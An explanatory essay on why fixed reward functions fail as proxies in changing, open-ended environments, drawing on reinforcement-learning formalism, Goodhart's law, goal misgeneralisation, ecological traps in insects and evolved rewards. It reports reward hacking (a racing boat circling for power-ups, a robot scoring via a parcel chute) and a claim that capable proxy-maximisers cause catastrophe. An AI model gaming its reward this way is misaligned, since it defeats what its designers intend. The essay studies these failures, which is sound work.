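# Why fixed reward functions become poor proxies in non-stationary, open-ended environments

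## Rewards, intended objectives and environments that change

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns to act by trial and error. The agent acts, its surroundings (the environment) respond, and a rule chosen by the designers, called the reward function, assigns a number to the result. Training pushes the agent towards whatever earns the most reward. The intended objective is what the designers or users want at a given time. The reward is only a stand-in for that objective, so researchers call it a proxy reward.

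A fixed reward is one that somebody writes, or fits to human judgements, and then leaves unchanged while the agent uses it. Some fixed rewards are flawed from the start. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) cites the example of a boat in a racing game that spun in circles collecting power-ups instead of following the track. A reward can also work well for months and then fail because the environment changes, new options or dangers appear, or people come to want something else. An environment is non-stationary if its rules, or the rewards appropriate to it, change over time. It is open-ended if it keeps producing situations and options that nobody could have listed in advance.

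### The Markov decision process

The standard model of an agent and its environment is the Markov decision process (MDP), which *Towards Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Khetarpal, Riemer et al., 2020) writes as a tuple, $\langle S, A, p, r, \gamma \rangle$. For a robot that carries parcels round a block of flats, each state in $S$ specifies where the robot is, how many parcels it holds and which doors are open. $A$ is the set of actions, such as moving, ringing a bell or putting a parcel down. The transition rule $p(s' \mid s, a)$ gives the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$, which locked doors and thieves can affect. The reward $r(s,a)$ is the number the robot receives for taking action $a$ in state $s$. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the present state contains everything about the past that affects the future.

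The agent tries to maximise the return, the sum of its rewards from now on, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward counts for about a third as much if it arrives ten steps later. A policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing actions, and its value is the average return it produces. If the numbers of states and actions are finite, some policy is at least as good as all the others.

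Nothing in this tuple carries a date. *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) describes stationarity, meaning that transition probabilities and rewards stay the same over time, as the key assumption in defining an MDP. To drop the assumption one adds a subscript. Run and Ding (2026), in *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity*, a survey of agents that adapt without retraining, write the process at time $t$ with its own states $S_t$, actions $A_t$, transition rule $P_t$ and reward $R_t$, and call the setting non-stationary when at least one component that matters to decisions changes. (The process counts as stationary again once time joins the description of the state, as Khetarpal and colleagues point out.)

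### Proxy loss

Now let two reward functions share one environment. $R_t$ is the intended reward, which scores outcomes as the designers or users would at time $t$. $\hat{R}$ is the proxy, and it has no subscript because it is fixed. Write $V_t^{\pi}(R)$ for the value of policy $\pi$ under reward $R$, given the transition rule, states and actions of time $t$. The agent follows $\hat{\pi}_t$, a policy that maximises $V_t^{\pi}(\hat{R})$. The proxy loss is what this costs by the intended objective:

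$$L_t = \max_{\pi} V_t^{\pi}(R_t) - V_t^{\hat{\pi}_t}(R_t)$$

The loss is never negative. It can be zero even when every number in $\hat{R}$ is wrong, because $\hat{R}$ affects the loss only through the policy it produces. If several policies tie for the best proxy score, the loss depends on which one the agent selects.

This definition also assumes that the agent knows its current environment perfectly, since $\hat{\pi}_t$ is the best policy for the proxy under the current transition rule. Real agents lag behind changes, and dynamic regret, the usual performance measure for changing environments, includes the resulting loss. Run and Ding define it as the summed difference between the value of an ideal policy for the current environment and the value of the policy the agent actually follows. Dynamic regret normally assumes that the reward is correct and the agent may adapt slowly, whereas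 proxy loss assumes that the agent adapts as quickly as possible and the reward may be wrong. As a further simplification, $L_t$ values each policy as if the current rules would last, which is reasonable when change is slow but poor when the agent's own actions bring about the next change.

A misspecified reward is a proxy with a large loss, meaning that pursuing it leads to clearly worse results, by the intended objective, than were attainable. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) uses a stricter definition, under which a reward is misspecified whenever it ranks outcomes differently from the true objective, even if it has not yet caused harm.

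### A delivery robot

Suppose the parcel robot's proxy reward is 1 for each parcel it drops at an address. Under the intended objective, a parcel that reaches its resident is worth 1 and one that goes missing is worth −2. The robot can drop 10 parcels an hour outside doors, or wait for residents and hand over 6 an hour without losing any. It can also stand idle, which scores 0 under both the proxy and the intended objective.

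In the first month, 98% of dropped parcels reach their residents, so an hour of fast dropping is worth 9.8 − 0.4 = 9.4, compared with 6 for an hour of handing parcels over. Fast dropping is therefore the best option as well as the one that scores highest on the proxy. The proxy loss is zero, even though the reward doesn't depend on whether residents get their parcels.

| Situation | Policy with the top proxy score | Proxy score per hour | Worth per hour | Best attainable | Proxy loss |
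|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 98% of dropped parcels arrive | fast dropping | 10 | 9.4 | 9.4 (fast dropping) | 0 |
| 60% arrive | fast dropping | 10 | −2 | 6 (handing over) | 8 |
| 98% arrive, but a new chute opens | chute | 30 | −60 | 9.4 (fast dropping) | 69.4 |
| 98% arrive, but residents dislike night deliveries | fast dropping at night | 10 | −10.2 | 0 (standing idle) | 10.2 |

In the second row $P_t$ has changed. Thieves have found the building, say, and only 60% of dropped parcels arrive. People want the same things as before, so this is pure environment drift. An hour of fast dropping delivers 6 parcels and loses 4, for a worth of −2, but still scores 10. If $q$ is the share that arrives, fast dropping is worth $30q - 20$ an hour, which falls below the 6 of handing over once $q$ drops under about 87%. Above that point the loss is zero, and below it the loss is $26 - 30q$. So a fall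 from 98% to 90% causes no loss, while a much smaller fall that crosses the threshold does. Run and Ding give a standard measure of how far an environment has moved, the variation budget, which adds up the largest step-to-step changes in $P_t$ and $R_t$. It is a poor guide to proxy loss because it measures the size of changes rather than whether they reverse a choice.

Installing a parcel chute in the building changes $S_t$ and $A_t$. The chute's sensor registers 30 drops an hour, but none of those parcels reaches anybody. The old options are unchanged, but the reward function now also scores an action that its designer never considered. New dangers cause the same problem. If a stairwell begins to flood, a reward with no term for flooding gives a soaked parcel the same score as a dry one.

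In the last row, $R_t$ itself has changed. Residents have come to dislike night deliveries, so a parcel that arrives at night is now worth −1, and a lost one is still worth −2. Ten drops at night are worth −9.8 − 0.4 = −10.2. Handing parcels over also wakes people and would be worth −6, so the robot should stand still until morning.

The original reward is more to blame for some of these failures than for others. If the designer had set the reward to 1 for each parcel received and −2 for each one lost, the robot would have switched to handing parcels over when the thieves came and would have left the chute alone, so neither would have done any harm. When $\hat{R}$ equals $R_t$, the proxy loss is zero under every transition rule. Drift in the transition rule therefore causes proxy loss only if the reward was already incomplete, by breaking a link on which the reward relied (here, from dropping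 to receiving). The better reward would still have failed with the night deliveries, because it was correct when the designer wrote it and became incorrect afterwards.

In the robot example, writing the complete reward looks easy, mostly because there are only four options and two outcomes. The formal results on proxies are less encouraging. Skalse and colleagues call a pair of reward functions hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the functions rank at least two of the policies in opposite orders. They prove that every pair is hackable over the set of all randomised policies, unless one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies alike.

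The robot's proxy already fails this test in the good first month. A robot that drops parcels fast for 37 minutes of each hour and then idles scores about 6.2 on the proxy but is worth about 5.8, while one that hands parcels over for the full hour scores 6 and is worth 6. The proxy ranks these two policies in the wrong order, but this does no harm because it still ranks the best policy first. Unhackability is a much stricter standard than zero proxy loss, as Skalse and colleagues acknowledge when they call their definitions conservative. But the definition refers to an environment and a set of policies, so a change in either can turn a harmless misranking into one that affects which policy ranks first.

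Khetarpal and colleagues classify non-stationary environments by whether the agent's actions drive the change. The driver is passive if the environment changes regardless of what the agent does, active if the change depends on the agent, and hybrid if both occur. Thieves who move into the district for their own reasons are a passive driver. If they come because a robot leaves parcels on doorsteps, the driver is active, and the robot's reward has helped cause the change that makes it a poor proxy.

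### Goodhart's law

The best-known statement about failing proxies comes from economics. In 1975, Charles Goodhart remarked of monetary policy that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". The version most people know, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", came later. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the rewording to Keith Hoskin and its popularity to Marilyn Strathern.

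Both wordings cover several mechanisms, which *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) separates into four variants. In the paper, $G$ is the goal and $M$ is the measure. In the regressional variant, $M$ is $G$ plus noise, so selecting the cases with the highest $M$ also selects for noise that raises $M$, and $G$ comes out lower than $M$ suggested. This affects every inexact measure. In the extremal variant, pushing for high $M$ leads to conditions where the old relation between $M$ and $G$ no longer holds. In the causal variant, the intervention itself changes the relation, as when someone relies on a wind-speed model and builds so many windmills that they slow the wind. The adversarial variant requires other agents with their own goals, such as the people in colonial India who supposedly bred cobras to collect the bounty on dead ones.

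A change of regime appears by name in the extremal variant. Manheim and Garrabrant divide it into cases where the model of $M$ and $G$ was too simple all along, and cases where the relation was correct in the region observed and is really different elsewhere. Their simple model of the latter is

$$G = M + x \ \text{ if } M \le a, \qquad G = M + y \ \text{ if } M > a$$

The chute fits this description. With ordinary fast dropping, worth is 0.6 below score. Only the chute can cross some boundary between 10 and 30 drops an hour, and past that boundary worth is 90 below score. Manheim and Garrabrant add that a regime change can also lie behind causal mistakes, and that adversaries can produce any of the other effects. Only the regressional variant never involves a regime change.

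However, these regimes are regions of the state space, which the optimiser enters by pushing the measure up. Drift over time needs no such push, since the robot drops 10 parcels an hour both before and after the thieves arrive. One can reuse the equation by replacing $M$ with the date on the right-hand side of each condition (worth is 0.6 below score before the thieves arrive and 12 below it afterwards), but then optimisation no longer causes the collapse. It only keeps the robot dropping parcels quickly while the reasons for doing so disappear. Goodhart's law is therefore not a full account of why proxies fail, because in cases of plain drift there isn't too much pressure on the measure.

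The harm from over-optimising a proxy depends on how its error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a weak law, under which over-optimising the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it is harmful. The paper proves that which law applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy between goal and measure, with long tails favouring Goodhart's law. When the tail is long, enormous discrepancies are rare but not negligibly so. An environment that keeps adding options seems likely to produce one with such a discrepancy eventually, and an agent maximising the measure would then choose it.

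The agent's own capability matters in a similar way. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves that a sufficiently capable agent that maximises a proxy will cause catastrophe unless the proxy contains an astronomical amount of information about the true reward. It also proves that, for agents with sufficiently limited capabilities, there can be even a modest proxy that improves on the present state of affairs. Both theorems are about a model whose assumptions a given system may not meet. They suggest that a fixed reward can become a poor proxy as the agent grows more capable, even if the environment doesn't change, because an agent that learns to reach more states in effect gains new options.

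### Open-ended environments

So far each change has been a single event that a careful designer might have foreseen. The harder case is an environment that keeps producing them. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, offer a formal definition of open-endedness. A system produces a sequence of artifacts, which may be designs, policies or anything else. An observer studies the artifacts up to time $t$ and uses them to predict the artifact at a later time $T$, with an error $\ell(t,T)$. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

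- Novelty: for every $t$ and every later $T$ there is a still later $T'$ with $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. If the observer stops learning at $t$, something less predictable always lies further ahead.
- Learnability: for every $t < t' < T$, $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. An observer who has watched for longer predicts better.

A television that shows random noise fails the novelty condition because an observer who has learned the distribution of the noise has nothing more to learn. One that jumps between unrelated channels fails the learnability condition because past channels don't help the observer predict the next. Whether a system counts as open-ended also depends on the time horizon. Hughes and colleagues estimate that AdA, an agent that learns from a space of 25 billion simulated task variants, stops producing much novelty after about a month of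 training, and they call such a system finitely open-ended.

The definition is about systems that produce artifacts, but it also applies to environments if we treat the artifacts as the situations and options an agent meets, and the observer as the designer who writes the reward. A fixed reward then corresponds to an observer who stopped learning at $t$. Novelty means that this designer's predictions get worse without limit. Because of learnability, a designer who keeps observing can learn from what happens, and so has some basis for revising the reward.

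It doesn't follow that the reward must fail. A surprising situation can be one that the old reward happens to score correctly. Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, who argue that safety research has to come before the deployment of open-ended agents, are explicit about this gap: they note that novelty and learnability alone don't yield a failure of alignment, because one also needs some notion of what people value. They add it by giving each artifact $A$ a harm $h(A)$. With $M_t$ for what the observer has learned by time $t$, the estimated risk of a later artifact is $R_t(A_{t'}) = \mathbb{E}[h(A_{t'}) \mid M_t]$ (here $R$ stands for risk, not reward), and the artifact is acceptably safe if this stays within a threshold $\epsilon$. Certification fails over time if

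$$\exists\, t < t' < t^* : \quad R_t(A_{t'}) \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ R_t(A_{t^*}) > \epsilon$$

In words, one artifact passes and a later, more novel one does not, so the first result was little evidence about the second. Sheth and colleagues give a similar condition for alignment with human values. Both conditions compare two different artifacts, so they fit the chute case. The cases of the thieves and the night deliveries need a stronger condition, because the same behaviour, fast dropping, goes from acceptable to harmful.

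In *An Information-Theoretic Definition for Open-Ended Learning*, Zhu and Van Roy (2026) object to using novelty and learnability as the test of open-endedness, because an agent could keep producing novel and learnable policies without getting better at anything. They propose measuring how much information about the environment an agent needs to reach a given level of expected reward. They call an environment open-ended if some agent can keep reaching levels for which that amount grows in proportion to time. This seems to be a better account of growing capability, but it defines improvement by the reward, so it is less useful when the reward itself is in doubt.

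### A wrong reward and a wrongly learned goal

An agent can also behave badly after a change even when its reward is correct. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent that had to visit coloured spheres in an order it did not know at the outset. In training, an expert bot visited the spheres in the correct order, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited them in the wrong order. The agent followed the anti-expert just as skilfully and collected one negative reward after another, although it could observe those rewards. It had learned to follow its partner, which in training had the same result as pursuing the intended goal. Shah and colleagues call this goal misgeneralisation and stress that the reward was never misspecified.

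The two failures differ in their effect on the reward. The agent's reward collapsed when the anti-expert arrived, so anyone watching it would have seen the problem. The delivery robot still earns 10 an hour after the thieves arrive, and a designer who watches only the reward sees nothing wrong. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) points out that both faults can occur in the same system. A falling reward may then lead the designer to fix the training but leave the reward function unchanged.

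The remedies differ too. Shah and colleagues also trained an agent to chop trees in a simulated world where trees grow back faster when more of them are left standing. As the agent became competent, it felled nearly all the trees and then earned almost no reward for a long time. The reward function was correct throughout, and with further training the agent learned to leave enough trees for the forest to regrow. (In a variant where felled forests could not regrow, it drove the trees extinct and could not recover.) By contrast, further training under a reward of 1 per drop would only make the delivery robot faster at dropping parcels.

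## Animals whose inherited rewards no longer track survival

An animal can't perceive its own fitness (roughly, how many surviving offspring it will leave). Instead, it inherits a tendency to approach cues that used to go with survival and reproduction, such as the glint of water or the colour of a mate. The cue resembles an artificial agent's proxy reward, and fitness resembles the intended objective. *Ecological and evolutionary traps* (Schlaepfer, Runge and Sherman, 2002) describes how a cue may stop predicting good outcomes when people suddenly alter an environment, while animals go on responding to it as before. Biologists call this an evolutionary trap, or an ecological trap if the animal is choosing where to live or breed.

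### How traps form and how populations escape them

A trap needs a cue that was once reliable and a change too fast for the animals to adjust to. Either the thing the cue marks gets worse, as when thieves found the delivery robot's building, or a new object displays the old cue, much as the parcel chute registered drops. Lake sturgeon are an example of the first kind. They time their spawning by water temperature and the moon, and *Mismatch in Chronology of Environmental Cues That Initiate Spawning Increases Predation Risk* links shifts in spawning dates under a changing climate to lower survival of the larvae.

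In a population model, *How the type of anthropogenic change alters the consequences of ecological traps* (2012) found that ecological traps are more likely to lead to extinction when they arise from the decay of existing habitat than from the addition of new trap habitat. This is presumably because an added trap leaves the good habitat in place for any animals that still choose it.

Robertson and Hutto (2006), in *A framework for understanding ecological traps and an evaluation of existing evidence*, say an unreliable cue creates a trap only if the animal chooses a habitat where its fitness is lower than it would have been elsewhere. The same comparison defines proxy loss. In the most severe traps, according to Robertson and Blumstein (2019), cues that were once associated with the highest fitness are now associated with the lowest, so animals prefer the worst option available.

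A population can escape this mismatch through natural selection, but often slowly. *Causes of maladaptation* lists several reasons for the delay: the population may have too little genetic variation in the relevant traits, the change may be too large, too abrupt or still under way, or adaptation may involve so many deaths that the population shrinks drastically. In *Trapped by habitat choice*, Mortier and Bonte (2020) selected spider mites for their choice of host plant over ten generations. The mites' initial preference for cucumber over tomato did not change, although it had become maladaptive by the end. In the 2012 population model, however, there is substantial scope for rapid evolution to save populations from extinction.

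An animal can learn to escape an evolutionary trap within its own lifetime. Greggor, Trimmer and colleagues, in *Challenges of Learning to Escape Evolutionary Traps*, distinguish two errors that an animal has to unlearn: approaching harmful options and avoiding beneficial ones. An animal that approaches something harmful can learn from the result if it survives, but one that always avoids a good option never finds out that it is good. *Win-stay/lose-switch, prospecting-based settlement strategy may not be adaptive under rapid environmental change* points out that some traps cannot be unlearned because the animal faces the decision only once in its life.

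### Beetles on bottles and mayflies on asphalt

In the best-known trap, reported by Gwynne and Rentz (1983) in *Beetles on the Bottle*, male jewel beetles in Western Australia tried to mate with "stubbies", the squat brown beer bottles that drivers threw from their cars. KUNC's *The Love That Dared Not Speak Its Name* (2013) recounts that the two biologists then placed four stubbies side by side on open ground. Two of the bottles attracted beetles within 30 minutes. Six males mounted the bottles in all, and each stayed until the researchers removed it. Another male held on while ants bit his genitals. In Live Science's *Why Beetles Have Sex with Beer Bottles*, Rentz recalled that ants had dragged beetles off the more attractive bottles, and that he saw pieces of many beetles nearby.

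Female jewel beetles are golden brown, much larger than the males and covered in small dimples. The bottles were also large and brown, with small bumps near the base. Gwynne and Rentz suggest that the colour and the reflections from the bumps attracted the males, but a test with four bottles cannot separate their effects. The effect on the population is even less certain. KUNC says that the beetles' numbers suffered and that brewers later switched to smooth glass, but cites no source for either claim.

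The mayfly evidence is much stronger. Kriska, Horváth and Andrikovics (1998), in *Why do mayflies lay their eggs en masse on dry asphalt roads?*, studied six species that emerge from a mountain creek about 30 km from Budapest. An asphalt road runs a few metres from the creek, and the mayflies swarmed, mated and laid eggs on it even when it was dry. A female's egg packet contains 6,000 to 9,000 eggs, and none of those laid on asphalt survive.

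The researchers suspected that the mayflies were looking for horizontally polarised light, whose waves vibrate mostly in the horizontal plane. Water reflects such light, and many aquatic insects use it to find water. To test this, the researchers laid 1 m by 2 m sheets of different materials on the road and changed their order at random. They counted how many mayflies landed on a 10 cm square of each sheet in 30 seconds. Over 14 counts on one evening in May 1996, 530 mayflies of one species landed on shiny black plastic, 10 on shiny white plastic and 4 on aluminium foil.

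Further comparisons ruled out the other explanations. Matt black cloth was about as dark as the black plastic but attracted almost no mayflies, so darkness didn't explain the attraction. The sheets were the same temperature, and the black and white plastics were the same material, so they presumably smelled the same. When the researchers held the black plastic upright, so that its reflections were no longer horizontally polarised, the mayflies ignored it. When they netted mayflies over the black plastic and released them on another surface, the mayflies flew back.

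Attraction also rose with the degree of polarisation, which was 55% for black plastic, 31% for dry asphalt, 15% for a slightly shiny black cloth that attracted a few mayflies, and 9% for the matt black cloth. The creek gave a patchier signal than the road because ripples scatter the reflections and light from under the water partly cancels their polarisation. Kriska and colleagues therefore call asphalt a supernormal stimulus, one that attracts an animal more strongly than the natural object does. A mayfly that follows the cue may prefer the road even when the creek is beside it. However, the researchers counted landings, not the share of each generation's eggs that ended up on the road, so the study provides little evidence of how much the attraction harms the population.

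### The taste for sugar

Writers on AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want, often use a human example instead. They argue that a taste for sweetness led our ancestors to ripe fruit when energy was scarce, and now leads us to eat more sugar than is good for us. *The evolution of personality disorders*, a review, similarly claims in passing that the yearning for fat and carbohydrates that once sent people after game and fruit now draws them to fast food and pastries, causing an obesity epidemic.

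This is plausible and useful as an illustration, but it is weak evidence for an evolutionary trap in the strict sense. The taste would have to lower survival or reproduction, and a rise in obesity does not establish that, especially if much of the harm comes after people have had their children. It is also hard to separate the effect of the taste from the effects of food prices, advertising and desk work, because no one can vary these one at a time across human history, the way Kriska and colleagues varied their test surfaces. People who use this example also tend to shift from discussing fitness to discussing health, which people care about for reasons unrelated to leaving descendants.

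### How far the analogy goes

The mayfly's signal is at least as strong over asphalt as over water, so, like the delivery robot's score, it does not reveal the loss. In this important respect, the signal resembles a reward function.

But nothing in the beetle or mayfly studies shows the insects learning from reward. They may inherit a rule such as "lay eggs where the light is horizontally polarised", which is closer to a fixed policy than to a reward function. An animal with a fixed policy would only repeat the same behaviour, instead of learning new ways to obtain a reward as an animal with an inherited reward function could. For many traps, it isn't clear which description is right. Robertson and Chalfoun (2016) judged in *Evolutionary traps as keys to understanding behavioral maladaptation* that researchers still poorly understood the sensory and cognitive mechanisms behind traps.

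Evolution also has no intentions. Fitness is a measure that biologists apply, and a beetle that tries to mate with a bottle has not failed to do what anybody wanted. Natural selection can revise an inherited response only through differences in survival and reproduction over generations, a process researchers have simulated with artificial agents. Conservationists cannot edit an animal's preferences, so they usually have to change the environment. KUNC reports that a manufacturer stopped painting electric-fence insulators red after hummingbirds mistook them for flowers and died, and that some hotels turn off their lights when sea turtles come ashore to lay eggs. AI designers, by contrast, can change a system's reward directly if they notice a problem.

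### Rewards that depend on the body

The sugar example also treats reward as a property of the food, when it depends on the eater too. Food is more pleasant to a hungry animal and warmth to a cold one, an effect that *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* calls alliesthesia. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, turn this into a formal model. They describe the body at time $t$ by a list of regulated quantities, $H_t = (h_{1,t}, \dots, h_{N,t})$, such as glucose, temperature and water. Each quantity has a set point $h_i^*$, its ideal level. The animal's drive is its distance from the set points:

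$$D(H_t) = \sqrt[m]{\sum_{i=1}^{N} |h_i^* - h_{i,t}|^n}$$

An outcome such as a meal changes the body by $K_t$, and its reward is the reduction in drive:

$$r(H_t, K_t) = D(H_t) - D(H_t + K_t)$$

The constants $m$ and $n$ shape the distance, and Keramati and Gutkin choose $n > m > 1$ to fit known behaviour. For example, let $m = 2$ and $n = 4$, and suppose a meal adds 2 units of energy. If only one quantity is away from its set point, the drive is the square of the shortfall.

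| State before the meal | Drive before | Drive after | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 units short of energy | 100 | 64 | 36 |
| 3 units short of energy | 9 | 1 | 8 |
| At the set point | 0 | 4 | −4 |
| 10 units short of energy and 10 of water | 141.4 | 118.7 | 22.7 |

The same meal is very rewarding to a starving animal and slightly punishing to a full one. In the last row, thirst reduces the value of food, which matches experiments where one need suppresses the pursuit of another.

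Keramati and Gutkin prove that an animal that maximises this reward also keeps its body as close as possible to the set points over time, provided that it discounts the future. If time moves in steps and the drive stays bounded, a rearrangement of the discounted sum gives the reason:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t (D_t - D_{t+1}) = D_0 - (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \gamma^{t-1} D_t$$

Here $D_t$ is short for $D(H_t)$. The starting drive $D_0$ is given, so the total on the left can rise only if the discounted drives on the right fall. Without discounting, the intermediate terms cancel over any finite stretch, leaving only the first drive minus the last. An animal that nearly starved and then recovered would score as well as one that had stayed healthy throughout.

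A reward of this kind can help an animal adapt when its surroundings change. In one experiment that Keramati and Gutkin model, a cue preceded a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature. Over eight days the animals learned to counteract the cooling when they perceived the cue, and their temperature stopped dropping. On the ninth day the cue came without ethanol, and the same response raised their temperature above normal. In the model, overshooting the set point is itself punishing, which gives the animals a corrective signal that the mayfly on asphalt lacks. After four sessions without ethanol, the response had weakened.

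The guarantee fails if the animal misjudges what it consumes. Digestion is slow, so Keramati and Gutkin suppose that the brain calculates reward from an estimate $\hat{K}_t$, based on taste and smell, while the true $K_t$ changes the body. They support this with an older experiment in which thirsty animals took up pecking a key when it earned them water by mouth, but not when the water went directly into the stomach. Yet satiation depended on the total amount of water received by either route.

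Saccharin tastes sweet but contains no calories, so an animal that estimates energy from sweetness will overestimate the reward. If a sip tastes like 2 units of energy to an animal 10 units short, the sip's estimated reward is 36. The animal is still 10 units short afterwards, so the next sip has the same estimated reward, unless the animal learns to correct its estimate. This is a possible mechanism for the sugar story, with sweetness as a proxy for energy, although a pastry, unlike saccharin, does contain calories.

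### Salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013) showed that a change in the body can quickly reverse the value of a cue. Their rats had learned to associate a cue with intensely salty water, which they had always avoided. As soon as the rats were short of salt, they approached the cue. Laboratory animals almost never experience sodium deficiency, as *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* notes, so the rats are unlikely to have learned this from past shortages.

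*Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports a matching reversal in dopamine neurons, brain cells involved in learning from reward. When rats with normal sodium levels tasted a salty solution, they licked less and these neurons' activity fell below baseline. After sodium depletion, the rats licked vigorously and the neurons' activity peaked higher than it had for sugar.

The homeostatic model can reproduce the reversal. Suppose a drink of salty water adds 5 units of sodium, with $m$ and $n$ as before. For an animal at the set point, the drink raises the drive from 0 to 25, for a reward of −25. For an animal 10 units short, it lowers the drive from 100 to 25, for a reward of 75. A learner that stored a single value for the cue would keep avoiding it until it had tasted the salt again while short of sodium. But Keramati and Gutkin also describe a version of the model in which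 the animal predicts what it will consume and works out the reward from its present bodily state, so it would change its behaviour at once.

These rats had never been short of sodium before, but their ancestors presumably had, often enough for natural selection to favour animals that monitor their sodium and value salt accordingly. The formula for reward never changes, but it includes the state of the body, so the reward for salt can vary with the animal's need. It therefore copes with changes in quantities that the body already regulates, as long as the senses estimate their effects correctly.

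A change without precedent can fall outside both conditions. A new poison that has no taste and disturbs nothing the animal monitors doesn't affect the reward at all. Or a new object may resemble food, like the floating plastic that some seabirds choose over fish. In the homeostatic model, reward depends on the state of the body, which makes this error worse. Plastic supplies no energy, so the bird stays hungry, and the hungrier it gets, the more rewarding the next piece appears.

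## Simulated agents with evolved and learned rewards

A computer can simulate hundreds of generations of agents in a day, which lets researchers watch a reward evolve, as they cannot in a wild population. Ackley and Littman built an early simulation of this kind in 1991. According to *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (2020), each agent inherited the starting weights of two neural networks, one that chose actions and one that evaluated the results. Learning changed only the action network during the agent's life. The evaluation network stayed fixed, so only evolution could revise it.

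### The best reward for a given agent

Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, turned the search for a good inherited reward into an optimisation problem. They separate the reward an agent learns from and the standard by which its designer judges it, which most work in reinforcement learning treats as the same thing. The designer's standard is a fitness function, which scores the agent's whole life. The best reward is whichever one leads the agent to the highest fitness on average. A longer treatment from 2010, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, gives the formula as

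$$r_A^* = \arg\max_{r_A \in \mathcal{R}_A} \; \mathbb{E}_{E \sim P(\mathcal{E})} \; \mathbb{E}_{h \sim \langle A(r_A),\, E \rangle} \{F(h)\}$$

$A$ is everything about how the agent learns and plans except its reward, and $\mathcal{R}_A$ is the set of rewards it can use. $P$ is a probability distribution over the set of environments $\mathcal{E}$. To score a candidate reward $r_A$, one draws an environment $E$ from $P$, runs the agent in it from birth with that reward, and records the history $h$ of its observations and actions. $F(h)$ is the fitness of that life. The two expectations average over chance events within a life and over environments. $F$ corresponds to the intended objective and $r_A$ to the proxy.

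The set $\mathcal{R}_A$ has to include a reward that copies fitness exactly, so the best reward never does worse than the copy. It can do better because these agents begin life knowing nothing and have limited time to learn, and a reward that copies fitness may give them too little guidance. This is consistent with the earlier result that a proxy identical to the intended reward has no proxy loss, because the definition of proxy loss assumes an agent that always finds the best policy for its reward.

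Because $P$ appears in the formula, the best reward is only best for a particular distribution of environments. Write $J_P(r)$ for the average fitness of an agent with reward $r$ when its environment comes from $P$, and $r_P^*$ for the best reward under $P$. If the distribution changes to $Q$, keeping the old reward costs

$$J_Q(r_Q^*) - J_Q(r_P^*)$$

This is the counterpart of proxy loss for agents that have to learn. It can't be negative, and it is zero if the old reward is still among the best. But an open-ended environment keeps adding situations to which $P$ gave no weight. The search does not favour rewards that handle them well, so the old reward will do so only by luck or because the new situations resemble the old ones.

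In a small 2009 experiment, Singh and colleagues placed food and water in two corners of a grid. Fitness was the number of time steps on which the agent wasn't hungry. Drinking didn't raise fitness directly, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat. The researchers tested 3,240 rewards over lives of 75,000 steps. All the rewards that did better than simply copying fitness penalised thirst, and the ideal penalty was small, at 0.04 per step. Some rewards made quenched thirst so attractive that the agent ate too seldom. In *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning*, Niekum (2010) evolved small programs to serve as rewards for the same task, and these did slightly better than the best reward from the original search.

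The thirst penalty relies on the fact that thirst prevented eating in every environment. If thirst stopped preventing eating, the penalty would still send the agent to the water with no benefit, much as the delivery robot's reward kept it dropping parcels after the thieves arrived.

### Boxes that stay empty until midlife

The best-known experiment in this framework adds a change during the agent's lifetime. A 6-by-6 grid contains two boxes, each in a randomly chosen corner. When the agent opens a closed box, the box stays half-open for one step, and any food inside escapes unless the agent eats it on that step. An open box has a 10% chance of closing at each step. Eating adds 1 to the agent's fitness and leaves it satiated for one step.

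Singh and colleagues tested about 54,000 rewards, which could depend on hunger and on the state of the boxes but not on the agent's location. The agent therefore had to learn the way to the boxes for itself. In the "constant" condition, a life lasts 10,000 steps and closed boxes always contain food. In the "step" condition, a life lasts 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first 10,000. The search found these rewards:

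| State of agent and boxes | Best reward, constant condition | Best reward, step condition |
|---|---|---|
| Satiated, both open | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| Satiated, one open | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one open | 0.2 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, one half-open and one closed | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| Hungry, both open | −0.01 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, one open and one closed | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, both closed | −0.02 | −0.05 |

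Both rewards encourage the agent to open boxes, although opening a box adds nothing to fitness. Before food arrives in the step condition, the agent loses only 0.01 on a step with a box half-open but 0.05 on every other step, so it does best by opening boxes as often as it can. The best fitness-based reward instead assigns −0.01 to every hungry state, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another in the first half of its life.

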